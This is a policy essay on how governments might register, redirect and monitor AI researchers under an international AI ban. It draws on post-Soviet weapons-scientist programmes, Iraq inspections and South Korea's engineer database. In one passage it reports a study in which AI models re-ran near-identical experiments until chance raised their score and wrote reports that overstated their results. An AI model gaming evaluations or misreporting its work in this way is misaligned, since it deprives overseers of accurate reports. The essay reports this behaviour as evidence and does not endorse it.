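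In 1992 Yevgeny Avrorin had wanted Western money for several civilian projects, including making diamonds with explosives. The same skill could support a harmless project in the Urals or, if the agency was right, a weapons programme in Iran. The danger depended on who employed the scientist and what else that employer wanted to know. The science centres were open throughout the period but did not prevent the journey.

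Knowledge could also leave Russia while the scientist stayed at home. Parrish and Robinson call this "brain drain through training". In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg on national security grounds, and there were other suspicious cases. By 2000 such teaching was a growing concern, alongside the emigration that officials had originally feared. A grant to an individual scientist does little to prevent it, because the university earns the fees. Counts of scientists who stayed in Russia also include professors who teach foreign missile engineers. The draft agreement on AI would at least address this problem directly, because it prohibits teaching as well as research.

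### Whether the money kept weapons institutes alive

Some critics thought the programmes did harm. In 1995 GAO pointed out that scientists with part-time ISTC grants might be spending the rest of their time on weapons. American newspapers concluded that American money could be helping to build Russian arms, and some members of Congress agreed. According to the National Research Council, ISTC officials replied that the centre had never meant to stop all weapons research in the former Soviet Union. The council's committee found no evidence that ISTC funds had supported military work.

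That reply doesn't address the stronger version of the objection, which is that the grants could help sustain weapons work they didn't pay for. If a foreign government pays a physicist for half the year, the institute can keep the physicist for less of its own money. It may then hold together a weapons team that would otherwise have broken up, even though every foreign dollar is spent on fuel cells.

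How much ISTC funding mattered depended on the institute. At the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre in Moscow, the ISTC supplied less than 2% of the budget in 1996, and the institute would have carried on without it. At some other institutes the committee visited, the share was between 10% and 50%. Losing that much money could have closed laboratories or left them without staff.

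Defenders of the programmes could answer that they feared what would happen if the weapons institutes emptied. Closing an institute in the mid-1990s would have left its experts without salaries while foreign recruiters were thought to be looking for them. For the United States, which had faced Soviet weapons for forty years, a team that stayed together in Russia was a more familiar problem than a designer working in Iran or North Korea. Given Western governments' priorities at the time, I think the defenders were right.

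By 2007 Russia's economy had been growing by about 6% a year since 1998, and many institutes were paying salaries regularly again. As the risk of scientists leaving in desperation fell, the grants increasingly helped institutes to compete for staff, which was never their purpose. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO visited said that IPP money helped them to recruit and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise have gone to the West. GAO warned that training a new generation at the same institutes could prolong the danger. The Energy Department replied that only one of the institutes visited still did weapons work, but GAO said that more than one had told its auditors that they did.

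The defenders' answer would be no use to a government enforcing an AI ban, because that government would have little reason to help a former AI company keep its research team together, ready to start again if the law changed. The government could partly avoid this problem by paying researchers to join other organisations.

### Judging prevention without a comparison

Evaluators cannot tell how many transfers the programmes prevented, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have done without them. The small number of known transfers could mean that the programmes worked very well or that they were hardly needed. Any of several other factors could have kept a scientist from going to Iran. Many had families in Russia, felt loyal to the country or could earn a living in business there. The Russian government restricted some of them, and the economy improved after 1998.

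By the end of 2000, American projects had reached at most about a third of the senior weapons scientists, and all the donors together had reached perhaps half. If most of the others had been ready to sell their skills, many more cases should have come to light, even allowing for secrecy. The programmes therefore probably prevented few departures. Given the committee's warning about Klaus Fuchs, preventing even a few could have been worth the money, but no evaluator has identified a particular scientist who would have gone to a hostile state without a grant.

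The case for the programmes is strongest for the 1990s, when scientists went months without pay. Many institute officials later told GAO that the IPP had been especially helpful in the late 1990s. The survey adds some evidence that Western grants made scientists less willing to leave. The case is weaker for later years, because the scientists had other income and the money reached many people with no weapons experience.

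A government that set up a similar programme under an AI ban could learn more about its effects by planning the evaluation in advance. It could interview researchers before the first payment, and follow those who never applied as well as those who did. If it could not fund every acceptable proposal, it could also choose by lottery among those of similar quality and risk. In March 2001 the State Department had 61 acceptable ISTC proposals that it did not fund. If it had used such a lottery, it could have compared the winners with the losers a few years later, and any large difference would probably have been due to the grants. Officials would reasonably want to fund the most dangerous experts without a lottery, but for everyone else it would be at least as fair as relying on the small differences in score that usually decide such competitions.

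## Deciding whether researchers need managing, and how many

A government enforcing an AI ban should first ask whether it needs a programme for researchers at all. It would not need one if its control of chips already stopped the dangerous research, or if AI systems had taken over that research from people. Otherwise it has to decide how many people to cover. The State Department began paying weapons scientists before anyone had counted them.

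### The case for controlling only the chips

Only a handful of companies make AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would therefore rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres.

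The clusters that companies use to train their best models are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be easy to find from its size and power consumption, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding a site with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. But a group that kept to the draft agreement's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations, so the group would need about eight years to reproduce it by the same methods.

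Better methods would shorten that time, but some of the most important ones mainly help people who have a lot of chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates which discoveries made training more efficient between 2017 and 2023. Two accounted for 88% of the estimated gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM. The other was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. The benefit of both depends on the scale of the training run.

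Much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may result from companies buying more chips every year. The computation needed for a given ability fell by an estimated factor of three each year from 2012 to 2023, when computing budgets were growing exponentially. If a ban stopped that growth, methods might improve much more slowly, even with no law about researchers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this idea. In its model, better methods raise an AI system's abilities only while there is enough computation to exploit them. If the number of chips were frozen, abilities would rise to a ceiling and stay there, however clever the researchers were. The paper also offers a rival explanation of the historical pattern, which is that researchers found methods suited to large clusters because they had large clusters. Researchers with only small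 clusters would look for different methods. We can't tell from the record what they would find, because computing budgets grew throughout the period.

### What researchers can do with few chips

The claim that chip limits alone would not stop research is based on *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). The paper lists 36 methods that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. Capping total operations at the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the methods, a similar share to the limit of eight H100s.

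The transformer is the most striking case. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. The draft agreement would let anyone perform 250 times as many in a single training run without permission.

This is compatible with what Gundlach and colleagues found. A small team discovered the transformer cheaply, and companies got most of the benefit later by using it in very large training runs. Under an AI ban, a similar discovery might do little harm while nobody could apply it at scale. But any government or company that later used a large cluster to break the agreement could use the discovery too, and others would have less time to react.

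Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. They leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the researchers used more computation than their papers report. But the researchers also had little reason to limit their use and could probably have managed with less. The study counts every method equally, however much it contributed. It also covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Barnett thinks discoveries about the later stages may need considerably less computation, in which case chip limits would stop even fewer of them.

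However, published experiments have been using more computing power. Each year, the number of operations they used rose about 2.5-fold and their hardware capacity about twofold, while performance per dollar rose only 1.3-fold. If these trends continued, the median discovery of 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett accepts that limits at that level might slow research. It might not need that many, though, because researchers who have plenty of chips tend to use them.

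A hidden cluster of that size could train a full model as well as run experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a version of Llama 3 that took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. If it is right, a thousand of DeepSeek's chips could have trained the model in about four months. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would find a cluster of roughly that size.

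For a ban of a year or two, controlling chips would probably be enough. Even at the historical rate, the computation needed for a given ability would fall only ninefold in two years, and it might well fall less. A ban lasting decades would give a few hidden researchers time to find many small improvements, or one large one. Barnett concludes that governments would need to combine limits on chips with other measures, such as laws. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists levers other than computing power and security as an open research question.

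### How far AI systems have taken over the research

A programme to manage researchers makes sense only while AI research needs them. AI systems have improved very quickly at the engineering side of that research. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), that time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Companies now use AI to write much of their code, and increasingly to test it.

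Coming up with a good idea and making it work is harder for AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a new method of improving a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both repeated near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports made the results look better than they were.

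Newer models, which probably knew the published method from their training data, did better but still failed to match it. This suggests that they have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that the results would have been much worse a year earlier. Their evidence comes from a single research problem.

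*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors then graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and some of the tests depended on judgement. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

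Evidence from inside a leading company points the other way. Anthropic gave METR access to unpublished data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

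These findings can all be true. If writing code took half of a researcher's week and AI did all of it, the researcher could get twice as much done and would still be indispensable. In late 2026, AI systems multiply what researchers can do, but people still choose the questions and check whether the answers are correct.

AI research may soon depend less on human researchers. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. A company that could have both might still gain from keeping some people, but a government could no longer assume that stopping human researchers from working would end the research.

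### What automation does to a programme for people

Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and computing power until AI systems are good enough at it, and that "after that point, only compute is needed". Anyone with enough unmonitored chips and a copy of a sufficiently capable model could then continue restricted research without hiring experts. Models take relatively few chips to run and almost no effort to copy.

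This would remove much of the reason for redirection. Foreign governments were thought to want Soviet weapons designers for their tacit knowledge. If a model has equivalent skill, a foreign government would do better to steal the model than to hire its developers, and a grant that keeps a developer at home would prevent very little. The home government's main task would be to guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior. A company can lock up weights, as it can plutonium, but a thief can copy them without removing the original.

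The need to manage researchers depends largely on when the ban begins. A ban would stop developers from training more capable models, but people would still know how to use existing ones. If it began before AI could do AI research by itself, and it worked, the research would still need people for as long as the ban lasted. If it began afterwards, a programme for researchers would address only a small part of the problem from the start. Given Scher's forecast about automation, a government should at least plan for the ban to begin after AI can do the research.

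A ban that began in 2026 or 2027 would probably fall between these extremes. A few capable people, each directing many AI agents, might do work that used to take a large team. A secret project would then need fewer recruits, so failing to reach even one expert would matter more. Many junior engineers would matter less, because AI could replace them. This favours a smaller programme than the size of today's AI companies would suggest. The programme should also cover people who have access to the weights of the strongest models or can run large clusters, whether or not they have published research.

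Automation helps enforcement in one respect because, as Scher notes, intensive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections when applied to AI systems than to people. A government could require a company to record everything its research agents do, but few people would accept the same recording of its employees at home.

### Counting the researchers

Scher and colleagues give several estimates of how many people matter, from fewer than 150 to tens of millions. The estimates cover different kinds of people, so it helps to know where each one comes from.

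The smallest estimate is the opinion of one executive, David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence. In a 2025 interview, he estimated that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to build a leading model with a very large computing budget. He was describing people fit to be in charge, who would need many others to build the model. Scher and colleagues think that the group critical to development probably numbers in the hundreds.

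The next estimate, about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, starts from lists of contributors to six models or model families. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 has 1,135 names, Meta's paper on Llama 3 has 559, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 has 470. The Chinese lists are shorter, with 199 names for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. The six lists total 2,708 names. Scher and colleagues then nearly doubled that total to allow for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that did not publish enough detail.

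The adjustment is a guess, and the lists are also flawed. Google accounts for 42% of the names, perhaps because it credits people more generously than its competitors. Someone who changed employers may appear twice. The lists date from 2024 and 2025, so they miss anyone hired since. Five thousand is a reasonable figure for planning, but the true number could easily be twice as high.

The lists also give a rough idea of which governments have authority over these people. American companies account for 2,164 of the names, or 80%, and Chinese companies for 544. The American share would probably be higher if Anthropic and xAI were included. These figures are by employer, which is a poor guide to nationality or residence. Google's main AI laboratory, for instance, has its headquarters in London. Still, the United States and China could reach most of the world's leading AI developers through a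 small number of employers if they acted before those employers dismissed their staff.

For a wider group, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Attendance is easy to count but a poor measure of expertise. Attendees include many students, as well as researchers who use machine learning to read medical scans or predict the weather, work that the draft agreement would encourage them to continue. The count may also miss company engineers who know how to keep a training run going on 100,000 chips but have never submitted a paper.

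Chip design and manufacturing add far more people. Ten companies, including Samsung, Huawei, Intel and TSMC, employ about 896,000 people, which Scher and colleagues round up to a million. Samsung and Huawei account for more than half of the total, and many of their employees make phones, televisions or network equipment. Companies based in South Korea employ about 35% of the total, those in the United States 26%, China 25%, Taiwan 9% and the Netherlands 5%. A programme that covered hardware would therefore need the cooperation of governments that matter much less for software.

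The largest estimate covers everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI. Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025. About 4.8 million people have taken computer scientist Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. The world has an estimated 47 million professional software developers. Some of these people could learn to do restricted research, but very few could do it now.

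| Who would be covered | Rough number | Who would be missed | Who would be included needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trusted to lead work on a frontier model | Under 150 | Engineers who make large training runs work; inventors of new approaches | Very few, though executives' opinions would decide the list |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | Recent leavers, academics, staff of small laboratories | People who worked on products, or on tasks that AI now does |
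| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | Company staff who no longer publish | Students, and researchers on permitted applications |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | 1 million | Almost all software researchers | Factory, sales and consumer electronics staff |
| People with basic AI skills | Tens of millions | Very few | Nearly everyone |

A larger group is not always more complete. A government that covered the 70,000 conference attendees instead of the 5,000 company staff would add many harmless people and could miss some of the most capable engineers. If it then moved on to the hardware companies, it would be covering a different profession.

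Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI. The science centres were trying to reach about as many senior weapons scientists. The AI researchers would be easier to find, since most work for well-known companies or have published under their own names. A government could start with payrolls and lists of contributors, neither of which the ISTC had for the closed cities.

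### How many would stop because of the law

Most researchers would obey a ban without any programme. Scher expects effort on frontier AI research to fall to 1–10% of its earlier level once the work becomes illegal. Penalties could include prison, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would withdraw. Scher calls the estimate informal and speculative, and warns that it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

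No survey of AI researchers supports the figure, and no comparable ban exists to test it against. Its direction is surely right, though, because an individual can't easily replace a salary, colleagues and thousands of chips after an employer shuts down its research, so many people would stop even if they disagreed with the ban. The post-Soviet experience is also somewhat reassuring, because very few weapons scientists are known to have helped hostile states, even when the scientists were poor and their government was weak.

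Whether 1% or 10% of the research effort remains matters a great deal. At the historical rate, a hundredfold fall in computation takes a little over four years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same fall would take about 42 years at a tenth of the effort and about 420 years at a hundredth. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since the remaining researchers could pursue the most promising ideas first and would get in each other's way less often. If progress fell only with the square root of effort, the hundredfold fall would take about 13 years at a tenth of the effort and 42 years at a hundredth. A government that expected progress to slow in proportion to effort might not bother with a programme for researchers, but one that expected the fall to take 13 years probably should.

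These calculations count only human effort. If AI systems made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, a 90% fall in the number of people would not slow the research at all. The estimate also assumes that governments want to enforce the law. A state running a secret project would protect its researchers from prosecution, and might punish those who refused to take part.

How the remaining effort is distributed may matter more than its size. One to ten per cent of the effort of 5,000 people equals 50 to 500 people working full time. Scattered across the world, working at home on borrowed chips, they might achieve little. But 500 is more than twice the number of people credited on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, and a government that gathered even a few dozen of the best in one place, with chips and a capable model, could make serious progress. A redirection programme is therefore most useful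 for stopping a foreign state or a rich company from assembling such a team. The law already deters ordinary employees who want a quiet life, so paying them would mostly waste money.

### Matching the size of the programme to what it does

A government can use different numbers from the table for different measures. Sending someone a letter that explains the law costs almost nothing and does no harm if it reaches the wrong person. Restricting someone's travel is a serious interference, and paying a salary for years is expensive. It makes sense to use the mild measures widely and the strong ones only where the danger is clear, which leads to a three-tier programme.

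The top tier would contain a few hundred people who could lead the development of a frontier model or who have unusual knowledge of how to develop one. Officials would deal with them individually and make each an attractive offer of permitted work. Any movement controls the government imposed would apply to this tier. Luan's estimate suggests a minimum of 150 people. The companies' own managers would have to help draw up the list, and a panel from outside the companies should check it, because a manager might leave out a rival or a valued friend.

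The middle tier would cover roughly 5,000 to 10,000 people. Most would be technical staff who currently work at the leading companies or had left in the previous two or three years. It would also include people with access to the weights of the most capable models, people who know how to run very large clusters, and academics with a record of relevant discoveries. They would go on the register and could apply for help in finding permitted work, but would otherwise live normally. Selection should depend more on what people had worked on than on who employed them, so that it excludes a company's marketing staff and includes capable researchers at small laboratories.

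The bottom tier would include tens of thousands of researchers whose lawful work comes close to what the ban prohibits. They would need to know where the limit is and whom to ask about it. The domestic agency in the draft agreement would already be responsible for keeping in touch with them, and nobody would need to track their careers. For everyone else, the ban would apply like any other criminal law.

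For hardware, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies instead of individuals, because a small group could not build a chip factory by itself. That would remove nearly a million people from consideration. They think there may be only a few thousand crucial hardware researchers. A government could add the most important chip designers to the middle tier if it found they were leaving for countries outside the agreement.

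These tiers would still miss some people. Scher and colleagues warn that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a completely different approach to AI, and such people may not work for a leading company or attend the usual conferences. Registering everyone with advanced mathematical or programming skills would burden millions of people and probably still not identify the few working on such an approach. A government would do better to accept this gap and rely on funders, colleagues and journals to notice unusual work.

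The register's membership would have to change as AI improved. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems can automate it. A government could use a similar list to review the tiers every six months or so. Once AI systems could do a job well, the government could release people registered only because they knew how to do it, and focus more on whoever could run those systems without supervision.

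## Registering researchers and checking compliance

A register of the top two tiers would hold perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 names, which is easy to maintain. Establishing what each person can do is much harder, and finding out whether any of them is breaking the ban is harder still. The IPP struggled for years with the first of these problems, and UN weapons inspectors in Iraq faced both.

### What officials would record

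Officials would need each covered researcher's name, contact details and current employer, and a reason for including them. The reason needs the most care, because it should show what a secret project might want the person for. "Ran training jobs on more than 10,000 chips until March 2026" does this, but "former Google employee" could also describe a salesman. Each entry should also give the evidence for the reason, and its date, so that the person can dispute it. Officials don't need to record anyone's politics or private correspondence.

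The domestic agency described in the draft agreement would be the natural keeper of the register, but it would both advise researchers and punish them. These jobs conflict because a researcher who is unsure whether a project is lawful will hesitate to ask an office that might prosecute. A government could have the advisory staff keep the register and make investigators apply for the entries they need.

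Other governments would want to know that the register was complete. The Research Controls division could test this by drawing up its own list of people who should be registered and asking the agency to show their entries. The division would not need a copy of the whole register.

The agency should register people by sending each of them a letter that gives the reason and explains how to appeal to someone outside the agency. They would then have to report any change of employer, say within a month. Leaving an AI company wouldn't be grounds for removal, because people take their knowledge with them. An entry could lapse after two years unless an official renewed it with fresh reasons.

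### Three ways to compile the list

A government can ask researchers to declare themselves, ask employers to name them, or search papers, code and lists of contributors.

Self-declaration is inexpensive and reaches people no employer would name, such as someone who left a laboratory a year ago, but the people the government most wants to find have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Its accuracy also depends on the consequences of registering. Some people will exaggerate their expertise if registration brings grants, and some will hide it if registration takes away their right to travel.

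Employers know who did what, and their payrolls and code records can confirm it. Scher expects an agreement to require organisations that might do restricted research to declare themselves and accept monitoring, so officials could start with those organisations. But a company asked to list its researchers may leave out its best people, or name everyone to be safe.

Public traces are useful because they don't require anyone's cooperation. The contributor lists for leading models already name thousands of people, but they don't distinguish those who solved hard problems from those who proofread. The lists would also go out of date quickly, because the draft agreement would ban publishing prohibited research.

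The best course is to use all three and check them against each other. Employers' lists would form the core, public traces would show whom the employers had left out, and researchers could correct their own entries. If a name appears on four papers about training methods but on no company's list, an official should find out why.

### How the IPP tried to verify expertise

The IPP relied mainly on declarations. According to GAO's 2007 audit, the American laboratory official who proposed a project assigned each participant to one of three categories: direct experience of developing, producing or testing weapons of mass destruction; indirect experience, with technologies that such weapons might use; or no relevant experience. To get paid, the participants then declared their own expertise in more detail, for instance basic knowledge of nuclear weapons design. The director of their institute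 and the ministry above it both certified the declaration.

The Energy Department told GAO that every project went through at least eight stages of review, and some through ten. A laboratory official assessed each project first. Later assessments came from a board of the national laboratories, the department, other agencies and the organisation that paid the scientists. Military auditors examined some projects afterwards.

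In practice, the reviewers relied heavily on one another. Senior representatives of five national laboratories said they lacked the time or means to check people's credentials and that this was mainly the department's job. The department usually checked only the main scientists on a project and a few of their colleagues. One of the paying organisations had never validated anybody's background and didn't think its contract required it to. The ISTC, which also handled payments, said it could not verify backgrounds and accepted the institutes' word. GAO found no project file with a written analysis of the participants' weapons experience.

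Reviewers had little information about participants' backgrounds in any case. Russia refused to supply résumés for scientists on projects funded through the ISTC. Three laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their backgrounds, so they relied on personal knowledge and anecdotes. One American official was confident that a $250,000 project on microorganisms employed former biological weapons scientists. When GAO's auditors visited in July 2007, the Russian project leader told them that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on such weapons, and the department cancelled the project that month.

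On another project, military auditors found that 90% of participants had no weapons experience. The American laboratory in charge replied that the auditors were "just plain wrong", because the Russians had been told not to discuss their past. GAO pointed out that the payment forms had not stopped them from declaring it. The project had already received $492,739, yet nobody outside Russia could settle the argument.

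Even a reliable check of the proposed team would have missed many of the people who did the work. Besides the project that grew from 27 people to 152, GAO described one to develop straw-burning boilers in Ukraine. The department reviewed 18 people for it, but only five of them were among the 24 who eventually received money. The department launched a shared database, the Expertise Accountability Tool, in October 2006 and expected to finish it in 2008, fourteen years after the programme began.

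A government managing its own AI researchers would have several advantages over the Energy Department. It could interview a person's former colleagues and compel domestic companies to hand over records. It could also require researchers to register before joining any monitored project, so that nobody was added to a team without a check. But the United States and China would face the Energy Department's old difficulty with each other, because each would depend on the other government to certify that country's researchers.

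Rules about who may join restricted projects also have little effect if officials rarely label projects as restricted. Hwang (2026), in *Foreign researchers joined classified projects without required security reviews*, reported this failure in South Korea, where an agency that funds research by small companies had classified only two of its 33,256 projects as security-related.

### The names that inspectors wanted from Iraq

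In November 2002, a UN Security Council resolution ordered Iraq to cooperate with inspectors looking for weapons of mass destruction. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspection commission (UNMOVIC), used his powers under the resolution to request the names of people associated with Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq said it had destroyed many of the relevant documents, so Blix reasoned in *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003) that the people who had done the work might be the best remaining source of information. He also thought it would be useful to learn that they now had peaceful jobs. Monitoring employment under the draft agreement has a similar purpose.

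Iraq handed over its list on 28 December, sixteen days after Blix's letter. It had more than 500 names, including nuclear staff, according to a joint press statement published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2002). About 400 of those people had worked on chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. Blix compared this with the records of UNSCOM, the commission that had inspected Iraq in the 1990s. Through interviews and documents, UNSCOM had learned of more than 3,500 people from those programmes, so Iraq had listed about 11% as many. After Blix complained in Baghdad, Iraq added some 80 names, which raised the figure to 14%.

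The inspectors could tell that Iraq's list of 400 names was incomplete only because they could compare it with UNSCOM's own records. Governments that sign an AI agreement should likewise compile lists of each other's researchers from public sources before the ban begins, while people are still publishing.

Iraq did better with its list of nuclear weapons staff. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war, quotes an account of an updated list of 430 key technical staff, with their current places of work, that covered "the great majority of essential staff". Both requests went to the same government in the same months. Iraq may have done better on the nuclear request because inspectors asked only for key staff, a much narrower group than everyone associated with a programme, and a narrow request is easier to meet and gives a government fewer excuses for not complying.

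Some of Iraq's later lists were narrower too. In February it named 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991, and Blix welcomed the list in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*. Iraq supplied 31 lists in all, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). Five of them named people who had handled or destroyed banned materials, including anthrax. The inspectors left on 18 March, days before the invasion, and before they could interview the anthrax group.

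Iraq's first list of scientists was badly incomplete, but this was poor evidence of a hidden arsenal, and investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons after the 2003 war. A government may leave names off a list because it is disorganised, proud or trying to protect its scientists. Missing names therefore justify more questions, but they should not by themselves count as proof of a secret AI project.

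### South Korea's database of engineers

South Korea is a more recent precedent for a democracy listing the employees of private companies. The government recorded 453 technology leaks between 2018 and 2021, and it particularly feared that Chinese companies were poaching the country's engineers. The *Act on Special Measures* (2022) aims to promote and protect strategic industries. *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* (Lee, 2022) describes the government's plan for a database of key engineers in 12 sectors, including semiconductors, batteries and robotics.

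Employers would supply the engineers' names, including those of foreign staff. In cases of severe leaks, the trade ministry could then look up when an engineer had left the country. The country's privacy law required the engineer's consent for this, so companies would have to ask each person first. Legal experts expected the government to amend that law. A register under an AI ban could hardly depend on consent, since anyone planning to break the ban would refuse.

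Companies were reluctant to hand over lists of their employees, although a ministry official said they had asked for restrictions themselves. Large companies treat the names of their top engineers as trade secrets, and some prevent staff from finding out who works in other departments. Companies worried that competitors would obtain the database and that listing employees for the government would look like calling them potential criminals. One senior engineer asked why officials should know about his holidays. A lawyer warned that the rules would make it harder to hire foreigners.

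Lee wrote before the ministry had asked companies for any names, so these objections are fears about what the database might do. The government has since added stronger penalties. AsiaOne's *South Korea's expanded espionage law takes effect* (2026) reports that since 13 September the country's espionage offences have covered spying for any foreign country, whereas before they covered only acts involving North Korea.

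Officials in South Korea could appeal partly to chipmakers' self-interest, because a chipmaker wants to keep its engineers and loses money when a rival hires them. A former AI company that has shut down its research under a ban would not have this reason to help register researchers, so officials would probably need penalties for employers that leave people off the register.

### Interviews

A register lists where researchers are supposed to be working, but officials need other methods to find out what they are doing. Scher catalogues 28 such methods, several of which involve questioning or watching people.

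Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. A good interview produces facts that someone can check, such as dates, colleagues' names and which chips a team used. If two members of the same team describe their year differently, investigators can follow up on the discrepancy. But a well-prepared liar with a simple story may pass, and an honest person may refuse to talk.

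In Iraq, most people whom inspectors asked for a private interview refused. The inspectors wanted privacy because officials had intimidated witnesses in the 1990s. The first 11 people they asked in Baghdad all insisted on speaking at the government's monitoring office or with an official present. Blix thought they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. Three later agreed to private interviews, which proved informative. According to a later briefing reproduced by Al-Bab, a website about the Arab world, 10 of 38 had accepted, and the inspectors planned to hold interviews abroad because they could not rule out pressure inside Iraq. In the end, 14 of 54 accepted.

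The nuclear inspectors did somewhat better by accepting compromises. They interviewed 17 people at places the inspectors chose. The scientists at first wanted an Iraqi observer present, then agreed to speak alone if they could tape the conversation, and eventually two spoke without a tape. Most of the interviews helped, though private interviews would have been more credible.

Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors. That would protect an American from a hostile Chinese interviewer, but if the researcher's own government runs the secret project, it would hear what the researcher said. An independent lawyer chosen by the researcher would offer some of the same protection without telling the government what was said.

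### Whistleblowers

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect secret projects. A whistleblower can reveal a site that inspectors didn't know existed and explain what the work is for. Whistleblowing also doesn't intrude on people who obey the law. Scher's model is an American programme that gives people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

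That formula would work against a company that a court can fine, but not against a secret government project, because nobody would collect a penalty from which to pay the 30%. Governments would instead have to promise a fixed sum, large enough to make up for a lost career, from a common fund.

Scher also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, since a person who exposes a state project may not be safe at home. Movement controls might still prevent relatives from leaving the country. One power could also use asylum as a disguised form of recruitment by offering it mainly to the other's best researchers. Settling whistleblowers in a third country, and keeping them subject to the ban there, would reduce suspicion of this.

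Insiders are much more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. Suppose each member of a secret team has a 3% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so within a year is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, for a team of 50, but only 14% for a team of five. In reality the chances are not independent, because organisers choose loyal people and colleagues influence one another. Even so, replacing 45 of the 50 people with AI agents would make a report less likely, because an agent's operator can stop it from contacting anyone.

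### Auditors, attestations and polygraphs

Embedded auditors would work full time inside organisations that officials already know about. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who is there every day learns what normal work looks like and hears about changes early. However, AI research is harder to confine to a monitored site than a reactor is, because a researcher can test an idea at home on a few chips. Auditors can give good assurance about what happens on a company's own computers, especially if software screens the code for them, but very little about what its employees do elsewhere. They also see commercial secrets and could take restricted methods with them when they leave.

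The science centres' own checks suggest that auditors are good at finding false claims in written records. GAO reported in 2001 that the worst violation the Ukrainian centre had uncovered was by a scientist who claimed pay for days when he was in hospital. Auditors could catch him because they had a timesheet to compare with the facts. They would have no timesheet to check if an AI researcher worked on a prohibited method in the evening.

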